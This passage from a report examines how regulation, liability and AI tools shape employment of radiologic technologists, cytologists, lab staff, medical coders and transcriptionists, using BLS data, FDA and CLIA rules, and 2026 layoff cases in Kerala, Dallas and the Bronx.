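Such terms can also allow less qualified staff to do a task. In 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, software that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a specialist reading them. In its main trial, the people taking the photographs had no experience of eye imaging and received four hours of training. A manufacturer that wants to sell to ordinary clinics has good reason to test its device with novice operators and to seek an authorization that defines the user broadly.

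A device's label mainly binds the manufacturer. US law generally leaves physicians free to use an authorized device in other ways, though a hospital that ignored the label would be easier to sue if a patient were harmed. Cytology laboratories have less freedom, because federal regulations (eCFR) require them to follow the manufacturer's instructions when they use automated screening devices.

### Qualifications in the laboratory

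The Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA), the federal rules for US laboratories, set staff qualifications by test complexity. They set none for the simplest tests, called waived tests. For moderately complex tests, a high school diploma and documented training are enough under eCFR's *Standard; Testing personnel qualifications*. Highly complex tests usually require at least an associate's degree in laboratory science or equivalent coursework and training, according to CDC's *Testing Personnel Qualifications*.

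A test's category depends partly on how much knowledge and judgment is needed to run it. A manufacturer that automates the difficult steps may therefore get a new version of the test into a lower category. The laboratory can then give the work to someone with less training, without any change in the law.

The personnel rules had their first major update since 1992 on December 28, 2024, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *CMS Implements First Major Updates to Lab Personnel Requirements in 30+ Years* (2025). The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the program, had proposed to let nurses with bachelor's degrees perform highly complex tests without additional laboratory training. It dropped the proposal after opposition that American Medical Technologists' *HHS Adopts First Major Update to CLIA Personnel Rules Since 1992* describes as overwhelming. CMS concluded that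 nursing courses don't cover subjects such as quality control in enough depth. Nurses can still do moderately complex tests, which include most bedside testing.

In July 2026, CMS and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention asked how CLIA should apply to AI that interprets results, and to "data-only facilities" that receive images or data but no specimen. Discoveries in Health Policy's *Tying Together* (2026) points out that the answer could determine whether a company that analyzes slides by computer is a software supplier or takes part in laboratory testing. If it counts as a laboratory, it may need its own certificate and qualified staff. The agencies did not propose any rules, and comments closed on September 14, according to Epstein Becker Green's *CMS Seeks Broad Stakeholder Input on CLIA Regulations*.

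### One hundred slides a day

In 1987 The Wall Street Journal reported on "Pap mills," laboratories where overworked screeners rushed through slides and missed cancers. Congress responded with CLIA the next year. The regulations limit each screener to 100 slides in 24 hours, examined over at least eight hours, and forbid laboratories to treat that maximum as a target. A supervisor must set each screener's limit and reassess it every six months. New York's standards, in Wadsworth Center's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026), shorten the interval between reassessments to three months during a screener's first year with a semi-automated device.

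AI raises the number of cases that fit under the limit. Under the FDA's terms for the Genius system, reviewing the software's gallery counts as half a slide, and reviewing both the gallery and the glass slide counts as one and a half:

0.5 × (gallery only) + 1.5 × (gallery and glass) + 1 × (glass only) ≤ 100

A screener who uses only the gallery can therefore review at most 200 cases a day, though many could work faster. In the study behind the authorization, one cytologist had a median review time of 148 seconds and another had 46. At those speeds, they would review about 195 and 626 cases in an eight-hour day, so the legal limit would restrict only the faster one.

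Suppose a laboratory receives 2,000 Pap tests a day. Under the workload limit, it needs at least 20 screeners without software. With software, screeners review a gallery for each test and also check one in ten on glass. This counts as 1,200 slides, so 12 screeners are enough. If time were the only constraint, nine could do the work, assuming 100 seconds for each gallery and the 4.8 minutes that FDA's *Cytology Workload* (2016) allows for each glass slide. The limit therefore preserves three of the 11 jobs that faster review would otherwise remove.

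Many laboratories switched to semi-automated imagers long ago. CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* reports that in 2003 the FDA set a limit of 200 slides a day for the first such imager. A laboratory that replaces that imager with an AI system can legally screen only slightly more slides a day, even if the new system is much faster.

CLIA also restricts where cytologists work. During the pandemic, CMS let them review digital slides away from the laboratory, but it withdrew that permission in September 2025. *CMS Memo Revokes Remote Review of Cytology Digital Images* (2025), from the American Society for Clinical Pathology (ASCP), attributes the withdrawal to CMS's conclusion that the law requires screening on the premises. ASCP (2026) disputes that reading of the law. The restriction makes it harder for one person at home to cover several small laboratories, but a company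 can still send all the slides to one large site.

### Coding without a license

No US state licenses medical coders. Many employers ask for a certificate from a professional association, but they can drop that requirement at any time. The cost of sending a wrong bill is what limits how a hospital assigns coding work.

Under the False Claims Act, a provider that knowingly submits a false claim to a federal program such as Medicare owes up to three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim that ranged from about $14,300 to $28,600 in 2025. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard and deliberate ignorance as well as actual knowledge. An honest coding mistake doesn't meet that standard, but a hospital that never checked its software would have trouble defending itself.

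Software makes per-claim penalties a greater risk because it can repeat one mistake across many claims. If it adds an unsupported code to 500 claims and the government overpays $40 on each, the government loses $20,000. Triple damages would be $60,000, but the minimum penalties would exceed $7 million. Cases usually settle for less than the maximum, and the government would have to prove that the hospital acted knowingly.

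Having a person approve each code doesn't remove the risk. In January 2026, affiliates of the health system Kaiser Permanente agreed to pay $556 million to settle government allegations that they had searched the histories of patients in Medicare's private plans for extra diagnoses and pressed physicians to add them to records after visits. The affiliates admitted no liability.

Liability gives hospitals a reason to employ auditors, but not to have a person code every record. The size of the random sample needed to estimate an error rate barely depends on the number of records. If a hospital audits 400 records a month at 10 minutes each, the work takes 67 hours, less than half of a full-time job, whether the software codes 4,000 records or 40,000. Audits by private insurers add work when the insurers dispute particular claims, but their contracts with hospitals don't generally require a human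 coder either.

### Duties of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, a category that includes AI in many medical devices. The hospital must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and they must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it.

These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to August 2, 2028 for AI covered by product legislation, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. National Law Review includes medical devices in the second group. The duties may never fully apply to imaging and laboratory software. The TÜV-Verband, an association of German testing companies, warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that a separate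 reform of medical device law could take such devices out of the Act. RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee has largely kept the European Commission's proposal for that reform.

Even when fully in force, the Act would not set how many scanners one person may oversee. It does set a number for remote biometric identification, where at least two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but it has no similar rule for hospitals. Software that only assigns billing codes probably falls outside the high-risk category.

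Recent US state laws mostly concern insurers' refusals to pay for care. Since January 2025, California has required a physician or other qualified clinician to make any denial based on medical necessity. Since September 2025, Texas has barred insurers' reviewers from using automated systems to make such denials. Arizona has required a medical director to review each one since July 2026. Insurers may still automate approvals. These laws protect work for clinicians at insurance companies but don't reserve any part of a hospital coder's job.

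### Whether the rules protect jobs

| Work | Who may do it | Limit on one person's work |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays in states with licensing | Licensed technologist or limited operator | Usually none |
| Mammograms, US | Technologist with specific training | None; minimum of 200 in two years |
| X-rays, UK | Trained person entitled by the employer | None |
| Highly complex laboratory tests, US | Person with qualifying education or experience | None, except in cytology |
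| Cervical slides, US | Qualified cytologist or pathologist | 100 slides a day; gallery reviews count half |
| Robotic blood draws, US | Robot, under a person trained in phlebotomy | Three machines |
| Medical coding, US | Anyone, or software | None |

A law that requires a licensed technologist at each scanner keeps the job from disappearing, but it ties employment to the number of scanners in use rather than the number of patients. If software shortens each scan, a hospital can close one of its scanners and employ fewer technologists. Where the law lets a technologist supervise an assistant from another room, the hospital can employ fewer technologists without closing any scanners.

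Rules also loosen or tighten over time. Medicare generally requires a physician to be immediately available during scans that use contrast agents. During the pandemic, it began letting physicians meet that requirement by live video, and it made this exception permanent in 2026. Cytologists lost their exception at about the same time. An employment forecast that assumes today's rules will stay fixed could therefore be too high or too low.

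The safety argument for the rules is that patients can't tell whether a technologist used too much radiation or a screener missed an abnormal cell. The Genius study shows that trained readers and local checks still matter when software helps. Across four laboratories, readers using AI caught 81.5% of high-grade precancers and cancers, compared with 74.0% in manual review. But the share rose from 54.4% to 83.8% at one laboratory and fell from 87.4% to 77.5% at another.

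Critics object that the rules also protect the people who already hold the jobs. ASRT tells technologists that licensing is a safeguard for "your career, your livelihood and the future of patient care." In a 2008 study, the economists Edward Timmons and Robert Thornton found that radiologic technologists earned a few percent more in states with licensing. In *CMS's CLIA Rule Now Fully in Effect* (2025), ASCP credits its own lobbying for keeping nursing degrees off the list for highly complex testing. The College of American Pathologists supported a route for nurses to perform tests. But in *Key Histocompatibility Personnel and Sanction Revisions in CLIA Updates Rule*, it strongly opposed letting people with a doctorate in clinical laboratory science direct high-complexity laboratories, a job that pathologists do.

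A self-interested rule can still be justified, but some of these rules fit the risk better than others. Mammography training covers positioning and compressing the breast, which directly affect the image. The ban on reading digital Pap slides off-site is harder to defend on safety grounds, because a qualified cytologist with a suitable screen sees the same image anywhere. A law reserving every heart scan for sonographers would be hard to justify for the basic questions on which nurses using guided ultrasound matched experts. It would be much easier to justify for assessing heart valves, which guided ultrasound doesn't currently cover.

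## Employment, vacancies and official projections

In 2013, Frey and Osborne gave US medical records staff a 91% probability of full automation and medical transcriptionists 89%. By 2025, the number of records staff had risen, while the number of transcriptionists had fallen by 39%. Unlike exposure scores and trials, employment figures can show whether a predicted decline happened. But they don't show the cause, and a change in job classifications can look like hiring or job loss.

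### What happened after the 2013 predictions

BLS counted employees and their pay in May 2013, the year Frey and Osborne published their probabilities. The latest count, from BLS (2026), is for May 2025. Both counts come from the same survey of employers, which excludes self-employed people, so its totals are slightly lower than the ones BLS uses for projections.

| Occupation | Frey and Osborne's probability | Employees, May 2013 | Employees, May 2025 | Change | Rise in median hourly pay | BLS projection, 2025–35 |
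|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologic technologists | 23% | 194,000 | 230,490 | +19% | 45% | +5% |
| Sonographers | 35% | 58,250 | 90,160 | +55% | 45% | +14% |
| Laboratory technologists and technicians | 90% and 47% | 319,720 | 332,940 | +4% | 29% | +3% |
| Records staff, current category only | 91% | 180,760 | 194,720 | +8% | 46% | +8% |
| Records staff, adjusted for the new classification | 91% | 180,760 | 232,820 | +29% | – | – |
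| Medical transcriptionists | 89% | 68,350 | 41,550 | −39% | 17% | −4% |

Records staff have two rows because the official job classification changed. In 2013 a single category covered records and health information technicians. The revised classification, which BLS has used since 2019, puts health information technologists and medical registrars in a separate category. They analyze clinical data and advise on record systems, and there were 38,100 of them in May 2025. Records staff grew 29% if this group is included and 8% if it is not. The 29% figure is closer to a like-for-like comparison, though it may include some people whom BLS would have counted elsewhere in 2013.

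The split also makes the rise in pay look smaller than it was. Median pay in the category rose 46% even though the workers who left it earn more, with a median of $32.70 an hour compared with $24.59 for those who stayed.

Frey and Osborne gave laboratory technologists a 90% probability of computerisation and technicians only 47%, although technicians run the more automated tests. BLS now publishes one count for both groups, so the national figures can't show which did better. My Next Move uses the combined projection on its page for technicians. Combined pay figures are also hard to interpret. In 2013 technologists earned a median of $28.09 an hour and technicians $18.26, so the combined median would fall if laboratories replaced some technologists with technicians, even if nobody's pay changed.

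Consumer prices rose about 38% over the 12 years. After inflation, pay rose about 5% for technologists and sonographers but fell about 6% for laboratory staff and about 15% for transcriptionists.

Frey and Osborne's probabilities partly matched the order of employment growth. The two occupations with the lowest probabilities grew by 19% and 55%, while laboratory staff barely grew and transcriptionists declined. But records staff also grew, despite having the highest probability, 91%. Frey and Osborne estimated what machines might become able to do in "a decade or two," and said they were not predicting how many jobs would be lost. Growth in records staff therefore doesn't strictly refute them, but the 91% was a poor guide to the next decade of hiring for a student choosing an occupation in 2013.

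Demand explains some of the growth. Employment among all healthcare practitioners and technical workers rose 27%, from 7.76 million to 9.82 million. Employment of radiologic technologists grew more slowly than that, and employment of laboratory staff much more slowly, so both occupations' shares of the group fell even though their numbers rose.

The survey's estimates also lag changes in employment. BLS pools three years of responses for each estimate, so the May 2025 figures include answers from late 2022. If hospitals began cutting coders in 2024, the figures would show only part of the decline.

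### How medical transcription shrank

Transcriptionists had the steepest decline in the table, and most of it came before the current generation of AI. BLS counted 54,070 of them in May 2016, which means employment fell by about 7.5% a year from 2013 to 2016 and by about 2.9% a year over the next nine years.

The decline slowed after 2016, when speech recognition improved a great deal. This suggests that the technology's accuracy was not the main cause, although speech recognition is the usual explanation for the decline and the Bureau of Labor Statistics also gives it.

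The spread of electronic records fits the dates better. The US government began paying hospitals and physicians to adopt them in 2011, and the share of hospitals with at least a basic system rose from under 10% in 2008 to about 84% in 2015. A physician who fills in a template on screen does not need to dictate the note. Most hospitals had made the change by 2016, so less dictation remained to be replaced.

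The match in timing isn't proof, because many employers introduced speech recognition and electronic records together. The transcriptionists still working after 2016 may also have been left with the dictation that software transcribed least accurately, such as long specialist letters.

Offshoring is harder to measure. Transcription companies have sent US dictation to India and other countries since the 1990s, but the employment survey doesn't record which jobs moved abroad. Some indirect evidence suggests that hospitals stopped doing the work themselves. About 36% of transcriptionists worked in hospitals in 2008, compared with 11% in 2025. Another 30% now work in administrative and support services, the industry that includes transcription companies. Median pay there is $33,280, compared with $46,750 in hospitals. Moving work to a contractor lowers average pay even if the work stays in the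 US, and it makes a later move abroad easier. These figures don't show how many of the 26,800 lost jobs were offshored.

BLS projected that the number of transcriptionists would grow by 8% from 2012 to 2022, but it fell. BLS now expects a fall of 4% by 2035, or about 0.4% a year. If employment kept falling at its recent rate of 2.9% a year, about 31,000 of the 42,000 jobs would remain in 2035, rather than the 40,200 that BLS projects. The projected 4% fall looks too small, given that physicians are adopting AI scribes.

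### How UK laboratories stopped reading most cervical slides

In the UK, cervical cytologists lost most of their work to a different test, not to software that reads slides. Automated reading had been tested earlier, in a Manchester trial of more than 70,000 samples that Henry Kitchener and colleagues published in 2011. Machine-assisted reading raised cytologists' productivity by 60% to 80%, but it was 8% less sensitive than manual reading for the precancerous changes that matter most, and the researchers advised against using it for routine screening.

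The replacement was a test for human papillomavirus (HPV), the virus that causes nearly all cervical cancers. A nurse takes the sample as before, but a laboratory analyzer first checks it for the genetic material of high-risk types of the virus. Cytologists examine the cells only if the result is positive. Wales switched completely in 2018, England by the end of 2019, Scotland in 2020 and Northern Ireland in 2023.

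In England's pilot, about 13% of women tested positive, so cytologists would read about 130 of every 1,000 samples instead of all of them. Those slides are more likely to contain abnormal cells, so they may take longer to read. Even if each took 50% longer, total reading time would fall by about 80%.

HPV testing also finds more precancers than cytology, so a negative result is reassuring for longer. In July 2025 England lengthened the interval after a negative test from three years to five for women aged 25 to 49. Over time, that cuts routine samples from those women by up to 40%, which affects the nurses who take them as well as the laboratories.

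England cut its cervical screening laboratories from nearly 50 to eight. Staff knew this was coming because the government had announced the switch to HPV testing in 2016, and many left before it happened. The National Audit Office reported a backlog of about 98,000 samples in March 2018. Some laboratories started HPV testing early because they no longer had enough people to read the slides. Anyone judging the occupation by its vacancies that year would have seen a shortage, even though the occupation was about to lose most of its work.

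No exposure score would have predicted the shift from reading slides to HPV testing, because raters assess whether AI could read a slide faster, and the HPV test removes the need to read it. BLS counts cytologists among all laboratory technologists and technicians, so US employment figures would not show a similar shift. A hospital that moved ten people from microscopes to HPV analyzers would report the same number of staff.

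### Radiologists, technologists and the 2016 prediction

The most famous prediction about imaging jobs was also based on one task. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that people should stop training radiologists because he expected software to read images better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten.

Michael Handel compared this and similar predictions with employment data in *Growth trends for selected occupations considered at risk from automation*, a 2022 review for BLS. The number of US radiologists who mainly treated patients rose from 36,493 in 2016 to 37,068 in 2019. Their share of all such physicians fell from 4.35% to 4.26%, continuing a gradual decline that began before Hinton's prediction. Handel points out that insurers' payments, aging and retirements affect demand for radiologists, and that their job includes many tasks besides reading images.

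Handel's counts stop in 2019, but demand for radiologists hasn't collapsed since. In BLS's May 2025 survey, radiologists earned a median of $202 an hour, more than anesthesiologists. In 2025 Hinton told The New York Times that his remark was only about image analysis and was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

The advice did not concern radiologic technologists, who produce the images. If the prediction behind it had come true, technologists might have been busier. Where patients wait because there are too few radiologists to read scans, software that read them instantly would remove the delay, and physicians could order more scans. Each extra scan would still need a technologist to position the patient.

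Technologists are now scarce. The American Society of Radiologic Technologists reports in *workforce shortages* (2026) that vacancy rates in all the major imaging fields remained at record highs in 2025. The estimated rate across imaging jobs was 19.5% in the East South Central region, which runs from Kentucky to Mississippi. In the society's 2023 survey, the national vacancy rate for radiographers was 18.1%, up from 6.2% two years earlier.

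ASRT represents technologists and has an interest in publicizing shortages. Pay offers an independent check, since employers who can't fill posts should raise it. From 2013 to 2025, technologists' median pay rose 45%, no more than the median for all US workers. Since 2019 it has risen by about 32%, slightly faster than the 28% for all workers. That fits a real but recent shortage. Hospitals that receive a fixed payment per scan may also be slow to raise wages.

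A shortage of technologists can hide the first effects of automation, as with the hospital that cancelled its four coding vacancies. When a hospital no longer needs to fill a vacant post, nobody loses a job, but a new graduate might have taken it.

### How the official projections treat AI

BLS expects four of the five occupations in the table to grow by 2035. To project an occupation, it estimates how many people each industry will employ and multiplies that by the occupation's share of the industry's jobs:

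jobs in an occupation = sum over industries of (industry employment × the occupation's share)

AI can affect these projections by changing an occupation's share of employment in an industry. If hospital employment grows by 10% and coders keep the same share, the number of hospital coders also grows by 10%. If software instead cuts their share by a fifth, the number falls by 12% (1.10 × 0.80 = 0.88).

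*Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* describes how BLS chooses those shares. BLS assumes that productivity and technology will advance as they have in the past, and departs from past trends only where it finds convincing evidence. The agency says this has usually worked, partly because employers take time to fit a new technology into their business. It also says that AI may make technology advance faster than before, and that its projections describe what would happen under its assumptions rather than forecast what will happen.

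For medical records specialists, these assumptions produce growth of 8%, from 200,700 jobs to 216,300. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) attributes the growth to an older population with more chronic disease, which will need more records coded, but adds that AI coding tools "may affect the demand for these workers." The projection allows for only a small effect. BLS expects private healthcare and social assistance to grow by 9.5%, so employment of records specialists would fall by only about 2% relative to the sector. On the same measure, employment would fall by about 4% for radiologic technologists and about 6% for laboratory staff, although records staff tend to score well above technologists on AI exposure.

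The comparison is rough because more than a quarter of the sector's new jobs are in services for elderly and disabled people, which employ few workers from any of these occupations. That affects all of the occupations in much the same way, so it doesn't explain why coders keep their share better than laboratory staff, for whom the Bureau of Labor Statistics does name automation as a factor reducing demand.

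Classification may be part of the reason, because medical coders do office work but the official system lists them among healthcare practitioners and technical occupations. BLS expects office and administrative support jobs to fall by 4.0%, a loss of 752,100, partly because of AI. It says most of the changes from its AI research are in computing, the arts and media, business and office work, and law.

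The earlier rule for hours gives another way to test the projected 8% growth in employment. If the number of records grows by 2% a year, it will be about 22% higher in 2035. For staff to grow by 8%, the time per record must then fall by about 12%. If it fell by 28%, as assumed in the earlier illustration of a records specialist who codes part of the day, employment would fall by about 12%, a loss of roughly 24,500 jobs instead of a gain of 15,600.

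A 12% saving over a decade would be modest even by the standards of the trials. The projections came out on August 27, 2026, before AKASA launched software to code hospital stays without review. If such products work as advertised, the assumption that technology will progress at its historical pace will be too cautious for coders. That assumption is more defensible for imaging, where machines that position patients are still at an early stage. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects 5% more radiologic technologists and 8% more MRI technologists because older people have more falls and cancers.

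The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that employment of sonographers will grow 14%, citing new uses of ultrasound in various specialties. Some of those uses are simple examinations that nurses can now do with guidance. The number of scans could therefore grow as the bureau expects without the number of sonographers growing.

### How well earlier projections did

Handel's review covers 27 occupations that well-known books and papers on automation had cited as at risk, such as truck drivers, cashiers and translators. Their combined employment grew by 7.5% between 2008 and 2018, close to the 7.8% that BLS had projected and slightly faster than total US employment. Employment grew by 13.9% in the occupations that only robots and recent AI were likely to affect, and by 2.7% in those that older computing had already affected.

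Handel concludes that the data show no general acceleration of job loss. Between 1999 and 2018, only about 15% of occupations shrank by a quarter or more per decade. Employment of transcriptionists has since fallen by about a third per decade, which would put them in that group.

BLS projected the total accurately but made large errors for individual occupations. Five of the 27 lost more than a fifth of their jobs between 2008 and 2018, and none of the BLS projections for these five came close to the actual loss.

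| Occupation | Projected change, 2008–18 | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | −11% | −51% |
| Computer programmers | −3% | −41% |
| Surgeons, except ophthalmologists | +17% | −30% |
| Journalists and news analysts | −6% | −28% |
| Reservation and ticket agents | +8% | −21% |

AI caused few of these declines. BLS's researchers attributed the fall in telemarketing jobs mainly to caller ID and "do not call" lists, and the projected fall in programming jobs mostly to offshoring. Like the HPV test, these causes were separate from the question of which tasks a machine could do. BLS was also too pessimistic about some jobs. It projected 22% growth in employment of interpreters and translators, but employment grew by 49% while machine translation was improving rapidly.

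Handel's review provides good evidence against the claim that automation was already destroying jobs at an unprecedented rate before 2020, but it is a much weaker guide to medical coding in the 2030s. Its employment data end in 2019, before language models could read a clinical note, and none of its 27 occupations is a medical records job. The review also wrongly treats Frey and Osborne's estimate that 47% of US jobs were at high risk as a prediction that 47% of jobs would disappear.

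BLS advises paying attention to the direction and relative size of a projected change rather than the exact number, which is sensible advice for someone choosing a career. But even the direction can be wrong, as it was for transcriptionists.

### Job adverts and young workers

Hiring should react to AI before total employment does, because an employer can stop recruiting without dismissing anyone. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) summarizes research that finds weaker demand for work exposed to AI since ChatGPT's release, with especially large falls in job adverts for entry-level roles. In a 2025 study of payroll records, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 16% relative to less exposed ones.

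Other researchers dispute the cause or the finding. Chandar found no systematic difference between more and less exposed occupations in the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey. A general slowdown in hiring also hits young people hardest, because they are looking for a first job. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger provide the best evidence that AI is involved. At firms that adopted AI, junior employment fell relative to senior employment, mainly because the firms hired fewer juniors rather than because more juniors left.

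*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses data from the same household survey up to September 2026. It finds a relative fall of about 12% for young workers in highly exposed jobs, yet the number of young people in those jobs hardly changed. Both can be true because the study compares young workers with older ones, and exposed jobs with others, as these invented figures show.

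| Change in employment | Exposed jobs | Other jobs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young workers | 0% | +8% | −8 points |
| Older workers | +3% | −2% | +5 points |

The relative fall is 13 points (−8 minus 5), although no young worker in an exposed job has been displaced. Here, the figure means that young people missed out on growth they would otherwise have shared, though newspaper readers who see "a 13% fall" may well imagine dismissals.

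These studies pool many occupations, so they don't show whether hospitals have hired fewer new coders. Job adverts are also an imperfect measure of hiring. A hospital may use one advert to fill ten posts, or leave an advert up for a year because nobody suitable applies. If it stops advertising for coders and starts advertising for coding auditors, the drop in coder adverts looks like displacement, but the hospital may have reallocated tasks.

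Autonomous coding raises concerns about how beginners will be trained, as well as about the number of jobs. Once it takes over the simple records on which new coders learn, the remaining work requires experience that they can no longer get in the usual way. AAPC, which certifies many US coders, already adds an "A" for apprentice to new coders' credentials until they have enough experience or training. A hospital has little reason to pay for a beginner's practice if a competitor can hire the coder afterward.

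Technologists are better protected because they do more of their learning before their first job. Sonography programs usually include supervised work with patients, while many records specialists enter with a short certificate and no clinical placement. AI can also be used for training. In the trial by Kumar and colleagues, residents who had practiced ultrasound with AI guidance later scanned faster and better without it. A coding department could similarly have beginners code a record themselves and then compare their codes with the software's draft, but this would take up time that the hospital bought the software to save.

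Even a slow decline in employment can substantially reduce openings for people trying to enter an occupation. BLS expects about 14,000 openings a year for medical records specialists, with only about 1,600 from growth and the rest to replace people who leave. If employment instead fell by 12% over the decade, as in the calculation above, and people left at the rate BLS expects, employers could make the whole reduction of about 2,450 jobs a year through attrition. Existing staff might hardly notice, but employers would fill only about 10,000 openings a year, 29% fewer than BLS projects.

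## Reports from employers, unions and workers

In 2026 several employers cut coding, billing or record-review jobs, and someone blamed AI for the cuts. Most of these cuts also have another plausible cause, such as a lost contract, work moving elsewhere or the employer's money problems. None of them involved radiographers or laboratory technologists.

| Employer | Jobs cut | Work | Reason to suspect AI | Other explanation |
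|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorroHealth, India | About 850 | Mostly medical coding | A former manager's account | Fewer orders, or work moving within India |
| Conifer, Texas | 1,037 | Hospital billing and related services | Its owner's investment in AI | Loss of a major contract |
| Montefiore, New York | 12 | Nurses' review of records for insurers | New software arrived months earlier | Staff elsewhere may do the work |
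| Revere Health, Utah | 177 | Apparently billing and collections | The announcement of its new contractor | Outsourcing |
| Innovaccer, US and India | 340 | Health-data software | The chief executive's email | A wider reorganization |

### The coders in Kerala

On July 3, 2026, CorroHealth, a Texas-based medical coding company, told staff at two offices in the Indian state of Kerala that it was their last day. Onmanorama's *US firm fires nearly 800 employees in Kerala* (2026) reports that about 600 people lost their jobs in Kochi and 200 in Kozhikode. Deccan Chronicle's *Kerala Govt Intervenes After Mass Layoffs at Kochi Healthcare Firm* (2026) puts the total at around 900. A later settlement covered about 850.

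CorroHealth blamed a decline in business for its plan to lay off employees in Kerala, according to The South First's *US-based firm puts on hold plan to terminate employees in Kerala* (2026). Employees didn't believe this, because the company was still recruiting in other parts of India.

The claim about AI comes mainly from Vishnu TP, a former operations manager. He told Onmanorama (2026) that a process that once took around 100 coders now needed about 20 people to check the software's output, and that the company was moving operations to Noida, Uttar Pradesh. But on the day of the layoffs, a dismissed manager named Vishnu, apparently the same person, had told Onmanorama that the main reason was CorroHealth's resentment of Kerala's labor rules, including double pay for overtime. He also said the company was hiring thousands of people in Uttar Pradesh and Hyderabad.

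Both accounts could be true, since a company that needs fewer coders may keep those who work where it finds them easiest to manage. But if every process had shrunk from 100 coders to 20, CorroHealth would have little reason to hire thousands more, unless it was growing very fast or the new staff did other work. Company figures could show whether either was true, or whether some processes had shrunk less.

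| Explanation | Records coded | Records per coder | Coders at other offices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer orders | Fall | Same | Same or fewer |
| Work moved within India | Same | Same | More |
| Automation | Same or rise | Rise | Same or fewer |

Relocation is the best-supported explanation so far, because the employees and a local legislator mention it, as does the manager in both accounts. AI may have contributed, but the evidence is one person's estimate for one process. Susanth Kurunthil, who runs the state's Infoparks technology parks, told Onmanorama that there was no evidence yet of layoffs specifically due to AI at the parks, though companies had hired noticeably fewer people than in 2025.

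### Why coding done abroad matters

US employment figures don't include medical coders in Kerala, even when they code American patients' records. Suppose US hospitals need the work of 100 coders, 60 in the US and 40 abroad, and software takes over 40% of that work.

| What happens | US coders | Coders abroad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Contractors abroad automate first | 60 | 0 | 60 |
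| US hospitals automate first | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Hospitals end foreign contracts and hire a few people at home to check the software | 66 | 0 | 66 |

In the second row, 40 people lose their jobs and the US figures don't change. In the last row, US employment rises by 10% while total employment falls by about a third. The growth in US medical records staff since 2013 therefore can't rule out displacement among the people who code US records.

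Work done abroad may well be automated first. A contractor that codes for many hospitals can spread the cost of software over more records, and hospitals can end a contract more easily than they can lay off their own staff.

Indian coders' low wages, however, weaken the case for replacing them with software. Manorama News' *മെഡിക്കൽ കോഡിങ്* (2026), an article on whether AI is killing medical coding jobs, mentions starting pay of up to 400,000 rupees (less than $5,000) a year. At eight records an hour, wages come to about $3 a record for a US coder on median pay and about 30 cents for a new coder in Kerala on that pay. Software costing 50 cents a record would save money only if it replaced the US coder. A contractor's overheads and profit narrow this gap, but some hospitals would still save more by automating the coding they do in the US than the coding they send to India.

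### Conifer's lost contract, and a new one

Conifer, a subsidiary of the hospital chain Tenet Healthcare, handles billing, payment collection and related work for hospitals. US employers must file a public notice before large layoffs. *Conifer's Health Solutions* (US WARN layoff notices), a copy of the notice data, lists 1,037 workers in Dallas, with a notice date of September 8, 2026 and an effective date of November 2. The listing gives no occupations, so it doesn't show how many were coders.

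The timing of the layoffs fits Conifer's loss of a contract. On February 2, CommonSpirit (2026), a Catholic health system with 138 hospital-based locations, announced that it would take over the billing work Conifer had done for it since 2012. It expected the change to take up to 11 months, and the layoffs fall within that period. Wicklund (2026), in *Conifer to lay off over 1,000 workers*, also places them in the aftermath of CommonSpirit's exit.

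CommonSpirit expects to pay $2.2 billion to leave its contract with Conifer, including about $1.9 billion to Tenet, Becker's Hospital Review reports. It believes leaving will let it collect more of what it bills, so its aim was not simply to save on wages. Someone still has to do the work. If CommonSpirit hired 800 people for it, the net loss would be 237 jobs rather than 1,037, though those hired might not be the people Conifer dismissed.

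AI could still have affected the size of the cut. Pennic (2026), in *The $1.9B Exit*, describes Tenet as "betting big on Conifer AI." One way to check is to compare the share of work lost with the share of staff cut. If a contractor lost 30% of its work, the lost contract would be enough to explain a 30% staff cut. After a 40% cut, each remaining worker would be doing about 17% more work, which software might explain.

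A month after those layoffs were due to take effect, Conifer was gaining work from another client, the New Hampshire health system Dartmouth Health, which is handing over the whole department that organizes and maintains its patient records. VTDigger's *Dartmouth Health cuts 51 positions in transition to Conifer Health Solutions* (2026) reports that 51 employees will lose their jobs around January 10, 2027, and another 56 have offers from Conifer.

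If Conifer does the work of those 107 people after hiring only 56, the rest of the work must go to its existing staff, to software or to people elsewhere, unless Dartmouth drops some of it. Saving money is the more obvious motive. Three months earlier, Dartmouth had laid off 124 people and eliminated 303 vacant posts amid rising costs and operating losses, according to Twenter (2026), in *Dartmouth Health lays off 124, cuts 303 open positions*.

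### Twelve nurses in the Bronx

In July 2026, 12 nurses lost their jobs at Montefiore, a New York hospital system. They worked in utilization review, which means reading a patient's file and showing the insurer that the treatment was medically necessary, and did not provide bedside care. The "decades of bedside experience" mentioned in their union's statement, NYSNA's *The Bronx Needs Real Nurses, Not AI!* (2026), refers to their earlier careers. TechSpot's *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI* (2026) reports that Marilyn Shuler, one of the 12, said the job also involved complex discussions about medication changes and discharge planning.

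The union's best evidence is the order of events. When the nurses returned from a 41-day strike in February, they had to start using Datavant, a tool that shortens the process of sending patient information to insurers. According to Prism (2026), they assumed it was meant to clear the strike backlog, but managers told them to keep using it after the number of cases returned to normal. On May 28, the hospital sent each nurse a letter giving 45 days' notice, according to the Bronx Times article *Twelve Montefiore nurses laid off to be replaced by AI*.

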